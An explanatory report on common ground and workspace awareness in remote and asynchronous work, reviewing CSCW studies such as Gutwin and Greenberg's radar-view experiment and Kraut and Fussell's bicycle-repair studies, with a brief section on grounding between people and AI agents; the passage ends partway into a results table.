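# Workspace awareness and lost common ground in remote and asynchronous work, with people and with AI agents

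## Common ground and awareness, and why distance weakens them

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and believe they share. In computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people use computers to work together, awareness means a person's understanding of what the others are doing. People in the same room get much of both without trying, but people who work apart, or on the same thing at different times, have to get them some other way and often don't.

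Suppose an accountant is halfway through the budget for a new clinic. In the evening she passes the spreadsheet to a colleague in another city and goes home. By morning the total is lower, two rows are gone and a third has a new figure. She does not know whether her colleague made the changes or gave someone else access, whether the new figure came from a supplier or is a placeholder, or whether the rows were deleted on purpose. She also cannot tell whether he read her note about the rent, or whether he has finished. If she writes to him about "the staffing problem", she cannot be sure that he still thinks there is one, or that he knows she has seen the new version.

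Most of these gaps are about what he did, but the last is about what the two of them can take for granted when they next talk. It is harder to repair because neither of them can find that information in the spreadsheet.

### Grounding and what it costs

The standard account, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) in *Grounding in Communication*, describes common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and holds that all collective action rests on it. Two pianists need it to play the same duet, and have to keep updating it to play in time. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, distinguishes two sources. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, above all their conversations. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two pediatricians who have just met can assume they share a lot of medical knowledge. The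 accountant and her colleague will still share the rules of bookkeeping in the morning, but they could more easily lose what they settled about the rent at four o'clock.

Every contribution to common ground has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She pauses and says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. He utters the question at the start, but he does not succeed in asking it until she has cleared up the phrase.

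Grounding is the process by which a speaker and their partner establish that the partner has understood what the speaker meant. They can stop when both believe the partner has understood well enough for their current purpose, a threshold called the grounding criterion. The absence of complaints is usually not enough evidence of this, so people look for positive signs, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention.

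How much evidence of understanding people want depends on how serious a misunderstanding would be. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes the number useless. In Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant needs less evidence that the friend has understood if he will be sitting at the bar that evening anyway.

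Clark and Brennan add that partners try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. What takes effort varies with the medium. They list eight properties that a medium may have or lack, and the table gives their 1991 ratings for three media. (A video call that someone records would also gain reviewability.)

| Property | Face-to-face talk | Video call | E-mail | What its absence costs |
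|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both are in the same surroundings | Yes | No | No | Pointing at or showing a thing becomes laborious or impossible |
| Visibility: each can see the other | Yes | Yes | No | Nods and puzzled looks do not reach the speaker |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | Intonation disappears, and typing takes longer than speech |
| Cotemporality: a message arrives as its author produces it | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody can time a response to a particular word, and correcting a partner becomes very expensive |
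| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | A listener cannot show understanding in mid-sentence |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | No | The reader has to work out what a message answers |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back to a message | No | No | Yes | Speech fades, so partners depend on memory |
| Revisability: the sender can correct a message privately | No | No | Yes | Speakers have to mend their slips in public |

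Two people on a video call can have visibility without copresence, meaning they see each other's faces but not what the other is working on or looking at.

Clark and Brennan count eleven costs. Formulating and producing a message fall to the speaker or writer, and receiving and understanding it fall to the addressee. Both share the other seven, which are starting up, delay, imprecise timing, changing speakers, showing things, faults and repairs. Reducing one cost can increase another, so e-mail is better than conversation in some ways and worse in others. A pause that would look like a withdrawal on the telephone goes unnoticed in a letter, and the writer can use the time to get the wording right. But e-mail makes it harder for the other person to repair a misunderstanding, so a sensible writer tries to prevent misunderstandings by guessing what the reader does not know. The accountant's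 colleague could have explained every changed cell, but this would have taken him all evening, and he might still have left out the one explanation she wanted.

### Two meanings of "mutual knowledge"

"Mutual knowledge" has two meanings in the literature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a fact is mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it. For example, if every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, that fact is mutual knowledge even if each student thinks she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, defines mutual knowledge as knowledge that the parties share and know they share, so the students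 lack it before anyone speaks. From here on, this report uses the term in Cramton's sense.

*Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), a newer entry also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds to the confusion by tying "mutual" to common ground, but it has the best office example. Betty tells Fred and Barney by e-mail that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each man separately, neither knows that the other has the information, but if she addresses both in one message, her visit becomes common ground between them.

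How far up does the "knows that the other knows" have to go? Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write *Eφ* for "everyone in the group knows φ", *E²φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and define common knowledge as the whole infinite series:

*Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …*

They prove that a group cannot reach this state by sending messages if delivery is not guaranteed. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how odd the consequences are. Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is cooking, which is restaurant A with probability 0.51 and restaurant B with probability 0.49. Each gains 2 if they meet at the right place, loses 4 by going to B alone, and otherwise gets nothing. Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer e-mails Joanna,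 Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance *ε* of being lost.

If Lizzi has sent her message and received no confirmation, either the message was lost, with probability *ε*, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability *(1 − ε)ε*. The chance that Joanna never got the message is therefore *1/(2 − ε)*, slightly more than one half. If Joanna has heard nothing, she goes to A, where the chef probably is, so Lizzi should go there too. The same reasoning applies to Joanna when she has Lizzi's message but no answer to her own confirmation, and then to each further confirmation in turn. However many confirmations get through, A remains the only rational choice, just as it would be if no one had sent a message.

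Real people would surely go to B after two or three messages, as Rubinstein recognised. One reply to the paradox is that paying attention to messages takes effort, so long chains of confirmations do not matter in practice. Another, from the philosopher Harvey Lederman, is that the argument works only if the players take each other's perfect rationality for granted, which ordinary people do not. Clark objects to the infinite series itself on psychological grounds. Even four levels for two people come to 30 propositions, and for a group of ten the total passes 11,000. He finds it more plausible that people rely instead on a shared basis, such as an agreement they made or an event they both witnessed. This fits well with the grounding criterion, which requires only that people understand each other well enough for their current purposes.

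Knowing that the other person also knows something still changes what people do. In an experiment by Thomas (2014), more participants attempted a risky joint choice when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both. A phone call about the deleted rows would give the accountant and her colleague this shared knowledge, but reopening the spreadsheet without her colleague's knowledge does not.

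### What awareness adds

Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, define awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that gives a context for one's own activity. It covers the content of a colleague's activity and its character, meaning how the activity bears on the group's goals. In *Portholes* (1992), a paper about linking separated offices, awareness includes knowing who is around, what is going on and who is talking with whom. Gutwin and Greenberg use the narrower term "workspace awareness" for an up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction with a shared workspace.

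Awareness is knowing what others are doing now, while common ground is what partners can assume they share. Either can exist without the other. Someone watching through a window as a stranger cooks is aware of what the stranger is doing but has almost no common ground with them. Two old colleagues who have not spoken since Friday have plenty of common ground, but each knows little about what the other is doing now.

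In practice, awareness keeps common ground up to date. Dourish and Bellotti watched recordings of four groups of three designers, all used to working together, who sat in separate rooms with audio or video links and planned an unstaffed post office in a shared text editor. Everyone's typing appeared on everyone's screen. Much of the talk made sense only in light of the text on screen, and the designers moved between separate work and close discussion as they noticed what the others were doing. The study had no comparison group and the designers could talk throughout, so it does not show how much the visible typing contributed on its own. It does show that people don't need to announce a change when everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it.

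Older systems relied on people to announce what they were doing, for instance by requiring a programmer to describe each change in an edit log. Dourish and Bellotti object that the person who writes the description does the work while others benefit. The writer also has to guess what will be relevant to readers, who receive it when the writer chooses to send it rather than when they need it.

When one partner stops seeing the work, only the other knows about each change, and both may go on assuming that their understanding is still shared. The accountant says "the staffing problem" and means the shortfall she left at six o'clock, but her colleague closed it at nine and thinks she means the new one. Nothing alerts them to the mismatch, because each sentence makes sense to the person who reads it. Cramton describes experiments by Rolv Blakar and colleagues that deliberately created this situation.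 One family member had to describe a marked route through a city so that another could follow it on a second map. The task was impossible because the maps differed in key respects, which neither person knew. Some participants questioned the maps, while others blamed the explanations.

Following the psychologists Robert Krauss and Susan Fussell, Cramton also says that people learn what their partners know in three ways: by observing their habits and surroundings directly, by interacting with them, and by inferring it from the groups they belong to. Distance removes most direct observation. It also slows interaction, and in one experiment a delay of 1.6 seconds in a listener's feedback was enough to disrupt a speaker's ability to refer to things efficiently. People can still infer what a partner knows from the groups they belong to, but this helps less when a team crosses professions, cultures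 or organisations.

Direct comparisons of groups generally point the same way. In three experiments that Cramton reviews, groups using live text conferencing exchanged information less completely than groups meeting face to face. In a later study, student groups spread over three universities had three weeks for asynchronous discussion, while groups in one room had 25 minutes. The dispersed groups still shared less of the information that only one member had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extra time may make up for some of the effect of distance. The experimenters also gave everyone an organized packet of clues, which most jobs don't provide.

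### Time, place and AI agents

CSCW research sorts collaboration by time and by place. Partners work at the same time (synchronously) or at different times (asynchronously), and in the same place or remotely. The two distinctions are independent. Day and night nurses share a ward but work at different times, and two people on a video call work at the same time in different places. In Clark and Brennan's terms, partners who start working remotely lose copresence first. Partners who start working at different times lose cotemporality and whatever depends on it, though they may gain a written record. The accountant and her colleague were both remote and asynchronous. Dourish and Bellotti thought that systems could gather awareness information from the work itself for such partners too, although most systems of the time offered this only to people working simultaneously.

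An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out multi-step work with software tools. Someone who gives it a task and comes back later is in much the same position as the accountant in the morning, finding altered files and perhaps a message about them. Clark doubts that people can have deep common ground with artificial agents. Chatbots have no biography and belong to no community except that of English speakers, so a physicist cannot tell whether to talk to one as they would to a fellow physicist. He thinks people manage by pretending that they are dealing with a real agent of a nonstandard type.

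His examples are conversational, and an agent that edits files also leaves work that a person can inspect. The grounding criterion strictly requires belief, but users don't need to decide whether a language model believes anything. They still need evidence that the agent interpreted an instruction as they meant it, and they need to know which of the facts they take for granted the agent had.

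## A shared drawing surface: how people follow each other's work

People can also lose track of each other while working at the same time. Suppose an architect and a nurse in different cities are drawing the floor plan of a clinic on an electronic whiteboard. They can talk, and whatever one draws appears in the other's copy. But the plan is larger than either screen. The architect has scrolled to the entrance and the nurse to the treatment rooms, so only a strip of corridor shows on both screens. When the architect says "I'll move this wall", the nurse sees nothing move. She doesn't know which wall he means, or whether he is about to push it into the room she is drawing.

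A whiteboard in this state, running a program called GroupSketchpad, is the first worked example in Gutwin and Greenberg's *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (2001). The framework is meant for designers of groupware, which is software for working in groups. It covers what people keep track of in a shared workspace, how they find it out and what they use it for.

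### Why the whiteboard is worse than a table

People use a shared drawing surface for more than storing drawings. John Tang observed small design teams in eight short sessions around large sheets of paper, and storing information made up only about a quarter of their activity at the surface. About half of the activity expressed ideas, and the remaining quarter managed the interaction, for example by signalling whose turn it was. Gestures accounted for some 35% of all actions. Greenberg and Gutwin (1998), in *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware*, recall that some early drawing programs treated the drawing surface as just a place to store drawings, and sent a line to the other person only after its author had finished it.

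Greenberg's group therefore built GroupSketch, a program that gave everyone the same view and showed every stroke and pointer movement as it happened. It suited close collaboration, but over a longer session people also want to work on their own. Once the software allowed that, they could no longer see what the others were doing.

Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons why awareness is poorer on such a whiteboard than at a table. Screens, mice and loudspeakers carry only a fraction of the sights and sounds that people at a table get from each other. Actions on a computer also give off less information. Their earlier draft, *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, compares picking up an object and carrying it away with selecting it and pressing "delete". Onlookers have several seconds to notice the first action and almost no time to notice the second. Finally,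 groupware often fails to show even the information it has. The architect's computer has to keep track of which part of the plan is on his screen, but the nurse's screen doesn't show her which part he is looking at.

The draft suggests that people at a real whiteboard would have to wear blinders, have their ears blocked and stand close to their own part of the drawing to get the same effect.

The framework borrows from research on fighter pilots, who speak of having good or bad "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley divides this into perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Pilots lose it because they receive more information than they can take in. The nurse could easily follow one architect working on one floor plan, but the software leaves out most of the information needed to do so. The framework therefore focuses more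 on getting information to people in a usable form than on how they interpret it.

### What people keep track of

The framework breaks workspace awareness down into the answers to simple questions. The table gives its elements, with the floor plan as an illustration.

| Question | Elements | What the nurse might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Presence, identity, authorship | Is anyone else here, who are they, and who is drawing that door? |
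| What | Action, intention, artifact | Is he moving a wall or erasing it, which wall, and what for? |
| Where | Location, gaze, view, reach | Where is he working and looking, what can he see, and what can he change? |
| How (past) | Action history, artifact history | How did the corridor get this narrow? |
| When (past) | Event history | When did the second sink appear? |
| Who, where and what (past) | Presence, location and action history | Who was here earlier, where did they go, and what have they been doing? |

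Reach is separate from view because some programs let people change things that are not on their screens. The framework leaves out the future because software can show what is happening or has happened, but people have to infer what comes next. Intention fits a little awkwardly with this, because the framework lists it under the present, as the goal an action belongs to, but later describes it as what the other person is going to do.

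Designers don't have to show everything in the table. If the nurse always drew the treatment rooms and the architect always drew the rest, for example, neither would need a display of the other's location. How much detail people need depends on how closely they are working together, and how often a display has to update depends on how fast the information changes.

Gutwin and Greenberg use the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perception-action cycle to explain how people keep this knowledge current. What people know directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know, which then directs the next look. At a table, the nurse knows that the architect is widening the entrance, so she glances now and then at the corridor. She sees the corridor wall shift towards her, realises that he needs more room than she thought, and checks the door of the first treatment room. On the whiteboard,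 she may know exactly where to look but has to scroll away from her own work to do so. Gutwin and Greenberg (1996) point out in *Workspace Awareness for Groupware* that such systems replace quick glances with slow, clumsy actions like scrolling. She will probably look less often, and what she knows will be out of date for longer.

### How they find out

People in a shared workspace learn about each other's work in three ways.

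Consequential communication is what people learn from seeing or hearing someone act when that person doesn't mean to inform them. Leon Segal, who studied crews of pilots, found that they spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was manipulating it. Segal took this to mean that they wanted to see the partner's actions as well as the display's contents. That seems plausible, though a display is also most worth reading while its contents are changing. In a clearer example from the psychologist Donald Norman, a captain reaches across the cockpit and lowers the landing-gear lever, and the first officer can see the movement without consciously paying attention. The captain is only trying to lower the wheels, but both pilots now know they are going down.

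Feedthrough is what people learn from seeing or hearing an object change as someone works on it. The name comes from "feedback", because the signs that show a person their own action has worked can also inform anyone else watching. At the air traffic control centre in Calgary, the departures controller cannot follow everything the arrivals controller does, but can infer what the colleague has just done when an incoming aircraft's label changes from "approaching" to "landed". Sounds, such as the snip of scissors, also provide feedthrough. Unlike consequential communication, feedthrough does not require the person to be in view, or even still present.

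Intentional communication is speech, writing or gesture meant to inform a partner. People sometimes say what they are doing, although Gutwin and Greenberg saw this mainly when someone had asked or when a group was dividing up the work. People also overhear each other, as on navy ships, where navigation teams talk on an open circuit and everyone can follow everyone else's conversations. Many people also keep up a running commentary addressed to nobody. Pairs laying out a newspaper said things like "I'll move this over here" as they worked. Christian Heath and Paul Luff observed controllers on the London Underground who cursed or sang a phrase of a song, seemingly to themselves, and others in the control room still learned from it.

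The framework classifies this muttering as intentional communication, but it could almost as well be consequential. A controller who curses at a screen may want colleagues to hear, may not care, or may be unable to say which. Heath and Luff explain such remarks as perhaps less obtrusive than informing a particular person, which suggests that speakers have their listeners in mind.

When the architect and the nurse have scrolled to different parts of the whiteboard, the first two ways fail. The architect's pointer is moving around the entrance, which is not on the nurse's screen, so she gets no consequential communication. The wall moves in her copy of the plan, but in a part she can't see, so there is no feedthrough either. Only talk is left, and they have to use it to tell each other where they are.

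### What they use it for

The first of the framework's five uses is managing coupling, which is how closely two people are working together. People who work side by side move between separate and joint tasks, and they watch each other for a good moment to switch. In a financial dealing room, Heath and Luff saw dealers time their remarks for the moment a colleague finished writing a ticket or swallowed a mouthful of lunch. The nurse cannot time her questions like this, so she will sometimes interrupt the architect in the middle of a measurement.

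Awareness also shortens talk, since people can point and say "this one" when they know what their partner can see. It helps them act in the right order and keep out of each other's way. Tang described "coordinated dances" of hands that avoided each other over a crowded sheet of paper without anyone speaking. Some groupware prevents collisions by locking an object while it is in use, but locking matters less when people can see who is using what.

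The fourth use is anticipation. Regional air traffic controllers hand a flight over to Calgary when it comes within 35 miles of the city, and the Calgary controller has to accept it by pressing a key with the cursor over the aircraft. When an aircraft appears at the edge of the radar screen, controllers often move the cursor there and wait for the handover signal. The fifth use is assistance. In one of Gutwin and Greenberg's sessions, two people were assembling a cardboard plan of a cathedral when one found "another triangle thing" and, without being asked, put it in place for the other. The helper had to know which pieces the partner still needed.

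The evidence for this part of the framework comes from other people's research and from Gutwin and Greenberg's own studies, which they describe as informal. They watched two pairs build the cathedral and nine pairs lay out a newspaper, did puzzles themselves with three people, and spent about six hours in a student newsroom and four in the control centre. This is good evidence that people use awareness in the ways listed, but it can't show how often they do or how much the work suffers when they can't.

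### Describing one's work or letting it show

One way to help the nurse would be to make the architect type a note whenever he changed something. This was close to standard practice when Dourish and Bellotti watched designers plan a post office in a shared text editor. They describe edit logs and a writing system called Quilt, which offered annotations, email and formal roles. If a colleague's role was "reviewer", others knew that she might comment on a text but would not rewrite it. Dourish and Bellotti object that a role shows only the character of someone's work, not its content, and that it restricts what each member of the group may do, even though a reviewer may find it easier to correct a sentence than to comment on it.

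Dourish and Bellotti's alternative is "shared feedback", in which the software collects information from people's work as they do it and shows it in the workspace. This spares everyone the effort and guesswork of edit logs. ShrEdit, the editor in their study, did part of this by showing everyone's typing. It imposed no roles, and the designers made up their own arrangements. One group gave each member a window that only that member would type in but everyone could read, and kept another window for all three. The designers hardly used the private windows available to them, perhaps because they wanted colleagues to see their work, though Dourish and Bellotti suspect that the pressure to produce joint results during the experiment also contributed.

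ShrEdit did not show where other people's cursors were, and the designers complained about this afterwards. It had commands for jumping to a colleague's position and for following a colleague's view, but the designers rarely used them. They said the controls were clumsy, and preferred to ask where someone was or scroll to where they expected to find them. In one exchange, a designer working on a different part of the document announced that "no salaries to pay" ought to be "fewer". A colleague replied "Huh?", then had to ask the third designer what he was doing, and learned that he was "down in the fax stuff".

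The designers learned some of what their partners were doing from the screen and the rest by talking. Their experience with the two commands suggests that information about a partner has to be visible all the time, because people who must run a command to see it will ask the partner instead.

### Putting the partner on the map

The radar view, a miniature of the whole workspace in a corner of the screen, meets this requirement. The first version that Gutwin and Greenberg built showed only objects moving. This was not enough in newspaper-layout sessions, so they added a rectangle showing the part of the workspace on each person's screen, miniature pointers, and later a photograph of each person. People also had trouble acting on what they saw in the miniature, so the last version let them point and move things directly in it. On the floor plan, the nurse would see the architect's rectangle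 over the entrance, his pointer inside it, and the wall moving towards her.

In *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support on the Usability of Real-Time Distributed Groupware* (1998, published in a journal in 1999), Gutwin and Greenberg tested how much this information helps. They had 40 people from the University of Calgary's student community work in pairs on diagrams of pipelines. The workspace was four times as wide and four times as tall as the screen. Partners sat in the same room and could see and hear each other, but not see each other's screens.

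Ten pairs started with the radar view and ten with a basic overview. Both were miniatures of the entire workspace. The basic overview marked only the user's own position, showed no pointers, and updated an object's position only after someone had finished moving it. The radar view also showed the partner's position, both people's pointers, and objects as they moved.

Each pair did three tasks. In the Follow task, one person had a paper map of ten joints that needed welding and had to guide the partner, who did the welding, to each one. In the Copy task, the two built identical structures at opposite ends of the workspace. Only the leader had a picture of the result, and had to indicate each piece to the other. In the Direct task, one person, the director, talked the other through adding six pieces of pipe. The director had a map but no main view, and could see the partner's progress only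 in the miniature.

| Task | Minutes, basic overview | Minutes, radar | Words of direction, basic overview | Words of direction, radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.58 | 3.21 | 221 | 99 |
| Copy | 3.12 | 3.36 | 73 | 129 |
| Direct | 4.39 | 3.19 | 281 | 224 |

These are averages for the first miniature each pair used. The radar cut the time by 30% in the Follow task and 27% in the Direct task, both statistically significant differences. The word counts cover only what people said to indicate places or pieces. The radar more than halved them in the Follow task, the only task where the difference was significant. After trying both miniatures, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar.

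The recordings show why the radar helped. With the basic overview, people had to describe locations, and their descriptions became long and sometimes wrong. One person directed a partner down and to the right, moved left herself, and sorted it out only after several more exchanges. With the radar, the welder could move one rectangle over another. In the Direct task, the director could see a mistake while the partner was still making it and call out "up, up, up, higher" until the partner reached the right place. This is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, but the evidence of understanding comes from movement on the screen, before the partner has finished acting. Directors with the basic overview had to wait for the partner to drop a piece of pipe or say "I'm here". If the partner was mistaken about the location, "I'm here" misled the director too.

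In the Copy task, the radar made no significant difference to time or words, and the averages favored the basic overview. This was partly because the basic overview already gave people what they needed. A leader could take a piece out of the stockpile and drop it, and the partner would see it in its new place. Several radar pairs also described pieces in words when they could have shown them. One leader noticed she was doing this and said that she kept forgetting "we can both see the same radar view". She knew what was on her own screen but forgot that her partner could see it too, so the display could not save her any talking.

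Perceived effort did not differ significantly in any of the tasks either. Gutwin and Greenberg suspect this was because of the questionnaire, since people who had seen only one miniature had nothing to compare it with. Pairs who moved from the radar to the basic overview found the second round harder despite their practice, and they were slower in the Follow and Direct tasks. The clear preference for the radar also suggests that it saved effort, but people can like a display for other reasons.

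The savings would probably be smaller than 25 or 30% in ordinary work. The Follow and Direct tasks consist almost entirely of getting someone to the right place, and the Direct task took away the director's main view, leaving only the miniature to go by. Gutwin and Greenberg expect real tasks to mix activities that benefit with others that don't. The experiment also added partner positions, pointers and moving objects at once, so we can't tell from the times how much each contributed.

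### Awareness of what?

The 2002 journal issue that published the framework opened with an essay criticizing the framework's central term, "awareness". Its author, the sociologist Kjeld Schmidt, argued that the word does not name any one thing. According to AcaWiki's *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, a summary of the essay, he found it used for anything from knowledge, as in "cancer awareness", to people monitoring each other or exchanging instant messages. Authors often failed to say what people were aware of. In the same issue, *Configuring awareness* (Heath, Sanchez Svensson and colleagues, 2002) called the concept relatively unexplored.

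Schmidt wanted researchers to study what people do to coordinate their work. The early field studies had found that colleagues fit their work together without interrupting each other to ask, remind or give orders. In his account, they do this by displaying their own conduct and monitoring that of others, and each side adjusts to the other. Displaying one's conduct well takes skill. In an earlier draft, Schmidt (1998) wrote that a competent worker discloses only what colleagues need, to avoid complicating their work, and compared this with acrobats who make a difficult act look effortless.

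In Gutwin and Greenberg's framework, awareness means understanding another person's interaction with a shared workspace, broken down into the elements in the table. It expressly excludes knowing who is around and available, and following the cues in a conversation. The term may have other problems, but this definition is specific enough for a designer to know what to put on the screen.

The framework deals less well with displaying. It defines consequential communication as one person acting while another picks up what is available, and intentional communication as one person setting out to inform another. Much of what Schmidt has in mind lies between the two, like the Underground controller who curses just loudly enough to be overheard. In the overview experiment, some people using the basic overview found that they could mark a spot by moving a piece of pipe back and forth, because every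 completed move showed up on their partner's miniature. The partner got the information by feedthrough, but the person moving the pipe intended to convey it. The framework does say that people must understand what a partner can see before they can communicate with gestures and objects, but it treats this as one use of awareness, whereas Schmidt would put it at the centre.

This difference affects how much a display should show. Showing more is generally better if people only pick up what others happen to give off, but if competent workers choose what to show, a display that shows everything, as the radar does, takes that choice away. An architect who tries three bad positions for a wall before finding a good one might not want the nurse to watch all four attempts. The designers who used ShrEdit neglected its private windows, which suggests that some people don't mind being watched, but they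 knew each other and were in an experiment. None of these studies tested whether people mind a display that shows everything.

The argument was still unsettled in 2016, when Schmidt and Randall wrote in *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'* that the field had reached "nothing remotely similar to consensus" on what the issue is. In the same collection, Greenberg and Gutwin's *Implications of We-Awareness to the Design of Distributed Groupware Tools* (2016) discussed "we-awareness", the inferences by which collaborators know that they are all aware of each other's awareness. The leader who forgot about the shared radar lacked this. Greenberg and Gutwin hold that we-awareness comes easily face to face, but that in groupware "there can be no awareness unless it is programmed in". Software has to capture the information, encode it, send it over a network and show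 it to someone else, and it can lose or alter something at each step. This is a good reason to doubt that the right concept would solve the design problem, but it leaves open which parts of people's conduct are worth capturing.

### Where the framework stops

Gutwin and Greenberg limit the framework to groups of two to five people who are creating or arranging things on a flat, medium-sized surface at the same time. They assume that everyone in the group always wants to know about everyone else. Keeping track of everyone would be overwhelming in a large virtual space with many people, so for that case they point to another model, in which people become less aware of each other the further apart they are. Their experiment tested only pairs, and they list the radar's performance with larger groups as an open question.

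The restriction to simultaneous work is just as important. The table of elements has rows for the past, but the accompanying catalogue of display techniques covers only the present, and catching up after an absence is a separate problem. Knowing what someone is doing now also doesn't always explain where the work is going. In a 2002 paper about breakdowns in a system called Virtual School, Carroll, Neale and colleagues argued that notifications usually cover collaborators' presence, tasks and actions but support long and complex activities poorly. They proposed the term "activity awareness" for what was missing. Even with a perfect radar view, the nurse could watch the architect move every wall and not know that he is preparing for a fire inspection next month, which will change half the plan.

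The framework also starts when both people are already in the workspace. Greenberg and Gutwin admit that, once they were comfortable with the software they had designed, "we did not use it". The prototypes had limitations, but they thought they would rarely have used even a finished version, because reaching the other person and starting the software took too much effort.

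## Bicycle repair and puzzles: what a shared view changes

The pairs in Gutwin and Greenberg's pipeline experiment worked on a screen, so the software could show each person what the other was doing. Repairing a machine with an expert's help over the telephone is harder, because the expert knows what to do but can't see the machine or the tools. Between 1996 and 2013, Robert Kraut, Susan Fussell, Darren Gergle and others published a series of experiments on what a remote helper gains from seeing the work. In the first two, adding a camera saved no time.

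### Three repairs on a ten-speed bicycle

Kraut, Miller and Siegel (1996), in *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks*, had 60 students replace a bicycle's seat, adjust its front brakes and install the front derailleur, which moves the chain between the front rings. Each student wore a hard hat with a small camera above the left eye and, in front of the right eye, a tiny monitor that displayed a repair manual. Fifteen students had only the manual. The other 45 could also talk to one of two experts, who had each worked in a bicycle repair shop for more than a year. Some of these pairs had only sound, some had sound and video, and some had video with a poorer audio link. The video showed the expert roughly what the student was facing.

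Having an expert cut the average repair time from 16.5 minutes to 7.5. Workers with an expert earned 79% of the available quality points, against 51% for those working alone, and 93% finished all three repairs, against 62%. By comparison, being one standard deviation better than average at mechanical work saved a worker only 2.4 minutes.

Pairs with video finished no more repairs than pairs with only audio, and they were no faster or more accurate.

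They did talk differently. Over the three repairs, workers without video described the state of the task about 55 times, compared with 40 times for workers with video. Experts without video said "yes" or "uh huh" about 13 times, compared with 8 for experts with video. Experts who could see the work followed 56% of workers' descriptions with help, and those who couldn't followed 42%. A worker on camera has little reason to say the wheel won't go in except to get help, whereas a worker off camera may just be keeping the expert informed.

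Experts with video also volunteered more help. In one step, attaching a cable between the brake pads, they did so an average of 7.4 times, compared with 3.8 times without video. This may be partly because experts were told to step in whenever a worker was doing something wrong, which is hard to do without seeing the bicycle.

None of this saved time. One explanation in the 1996 paper is that people make up for a missing picture by talking more. Another is that the measurements were too crude to detect a small benefit. Neither could be checked without knowing how long the same repairs take when the helper is in the room.

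Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003), in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, therefore added a second experiment. Each of 25 workers did one repair with the helper at their side, one with audio and video, and one with audio only. Repairs took 9 minutes side by side and 13 minutes in both remote conditions. Pairs needed 80 utterances side by side, 138 with video and 123 with audio only, but the difference between the two remote conditions was not significant. The side-by-side repairs were also rated slightly better, though the difference fell just short of significance.

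So talking more did not fully make up for the distance, and the camera did not reduce the gap at all. Results did not differ significantly between the three professional helpers and the nine novices. The novices had done the repairs themselves as participants and watched a training video, so they probably knew enough for these three jobs.

### Why the camera view was not really shared

The headset's picture was too coarse for close-ups and lagged when the worker moved. Its camera had a narrower field of view than the worker's eyes and did not always point where the worker was looking. Small parts and anything on the far side of the bicycle were often out of frame.

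These faults also left both people unsure what the helper could see. In one exchange, a worker held up a part and said "Look at this", and the helper replied "Look at what?" Workers asked "Can you see the table?" and helpers volunteered that they couldn't quite see the derailleur. Pairs using video talked more about what they saw, knew or understood than pairs in the other two conditions. The time they spent lining up the camera may have offset the time they saved by saying "this one".

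The worker's monitor also showed the camera picture, so in principle the worker could have checked what the helper could see, but people still asked. This is a bit like what happened in the pipeline experiment, where the leader kept forgetting that her partner could see the same radar view.

Workers could put a part in front of the camera and say "this", but helpers could not point to anything on the bicycle and rarely used such words. "If I could point to it, it's right there," one helper complained. When partners worked side by side, both used pointing words and gestures freely, and their references to parts were much shorter than over audio.

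Kraut and colleagues thought it unlikely that the helper also needed to see the worker's face, because many earlier studies had found no benefit from video of people's heads. They recommended a wider view, support for pointing, and some way to follow where a partner is looking. They also wanted each person to understand clearly what the other can see. This is mutual knowledge in Cramton's sense, and sending video is not enough to create it.

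Later work supports the idea that the problem was this particular camera set-up. In a robot-building task by Fussell, Setlock and Kraut (2003), helpers gave better guidance with a wide-angle camera showing the whole work area than with a head-mounted one, and pairs with views of the workspace did better than pairs with only audio. The bicycle experiments show that a bad view of the work can be no help, but they don't isolate the benefit of a good one, because sitting next to someone also provides gestures, faces and a common space.

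### A puzzle with an adjustable view

To isolate the effect of the shared view, the researchers moved the task onto a computer. A helper and a worker sit at separate screens. The helper sees a finished pattern of four coloured blocks, which the worker can't see but has to reproduce by choosing from eight blocks. They can talk, but only the worker can move the blocks. The helper's screen also has space for a copy of the worker's work area. Because software draws this copy, the experimenters can delay it, rotate it, crop it or leave it black.

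Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, gave 12 pairs 24 puzzles each, some with a live view, some with a view delayed by three seconds and some with no view. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, repeated the experiment with other blocks and added two more. The table gives the average time per puzzle.

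| Experiment | Pairs | What the helper saw of the work area | Seconds per puzzle |
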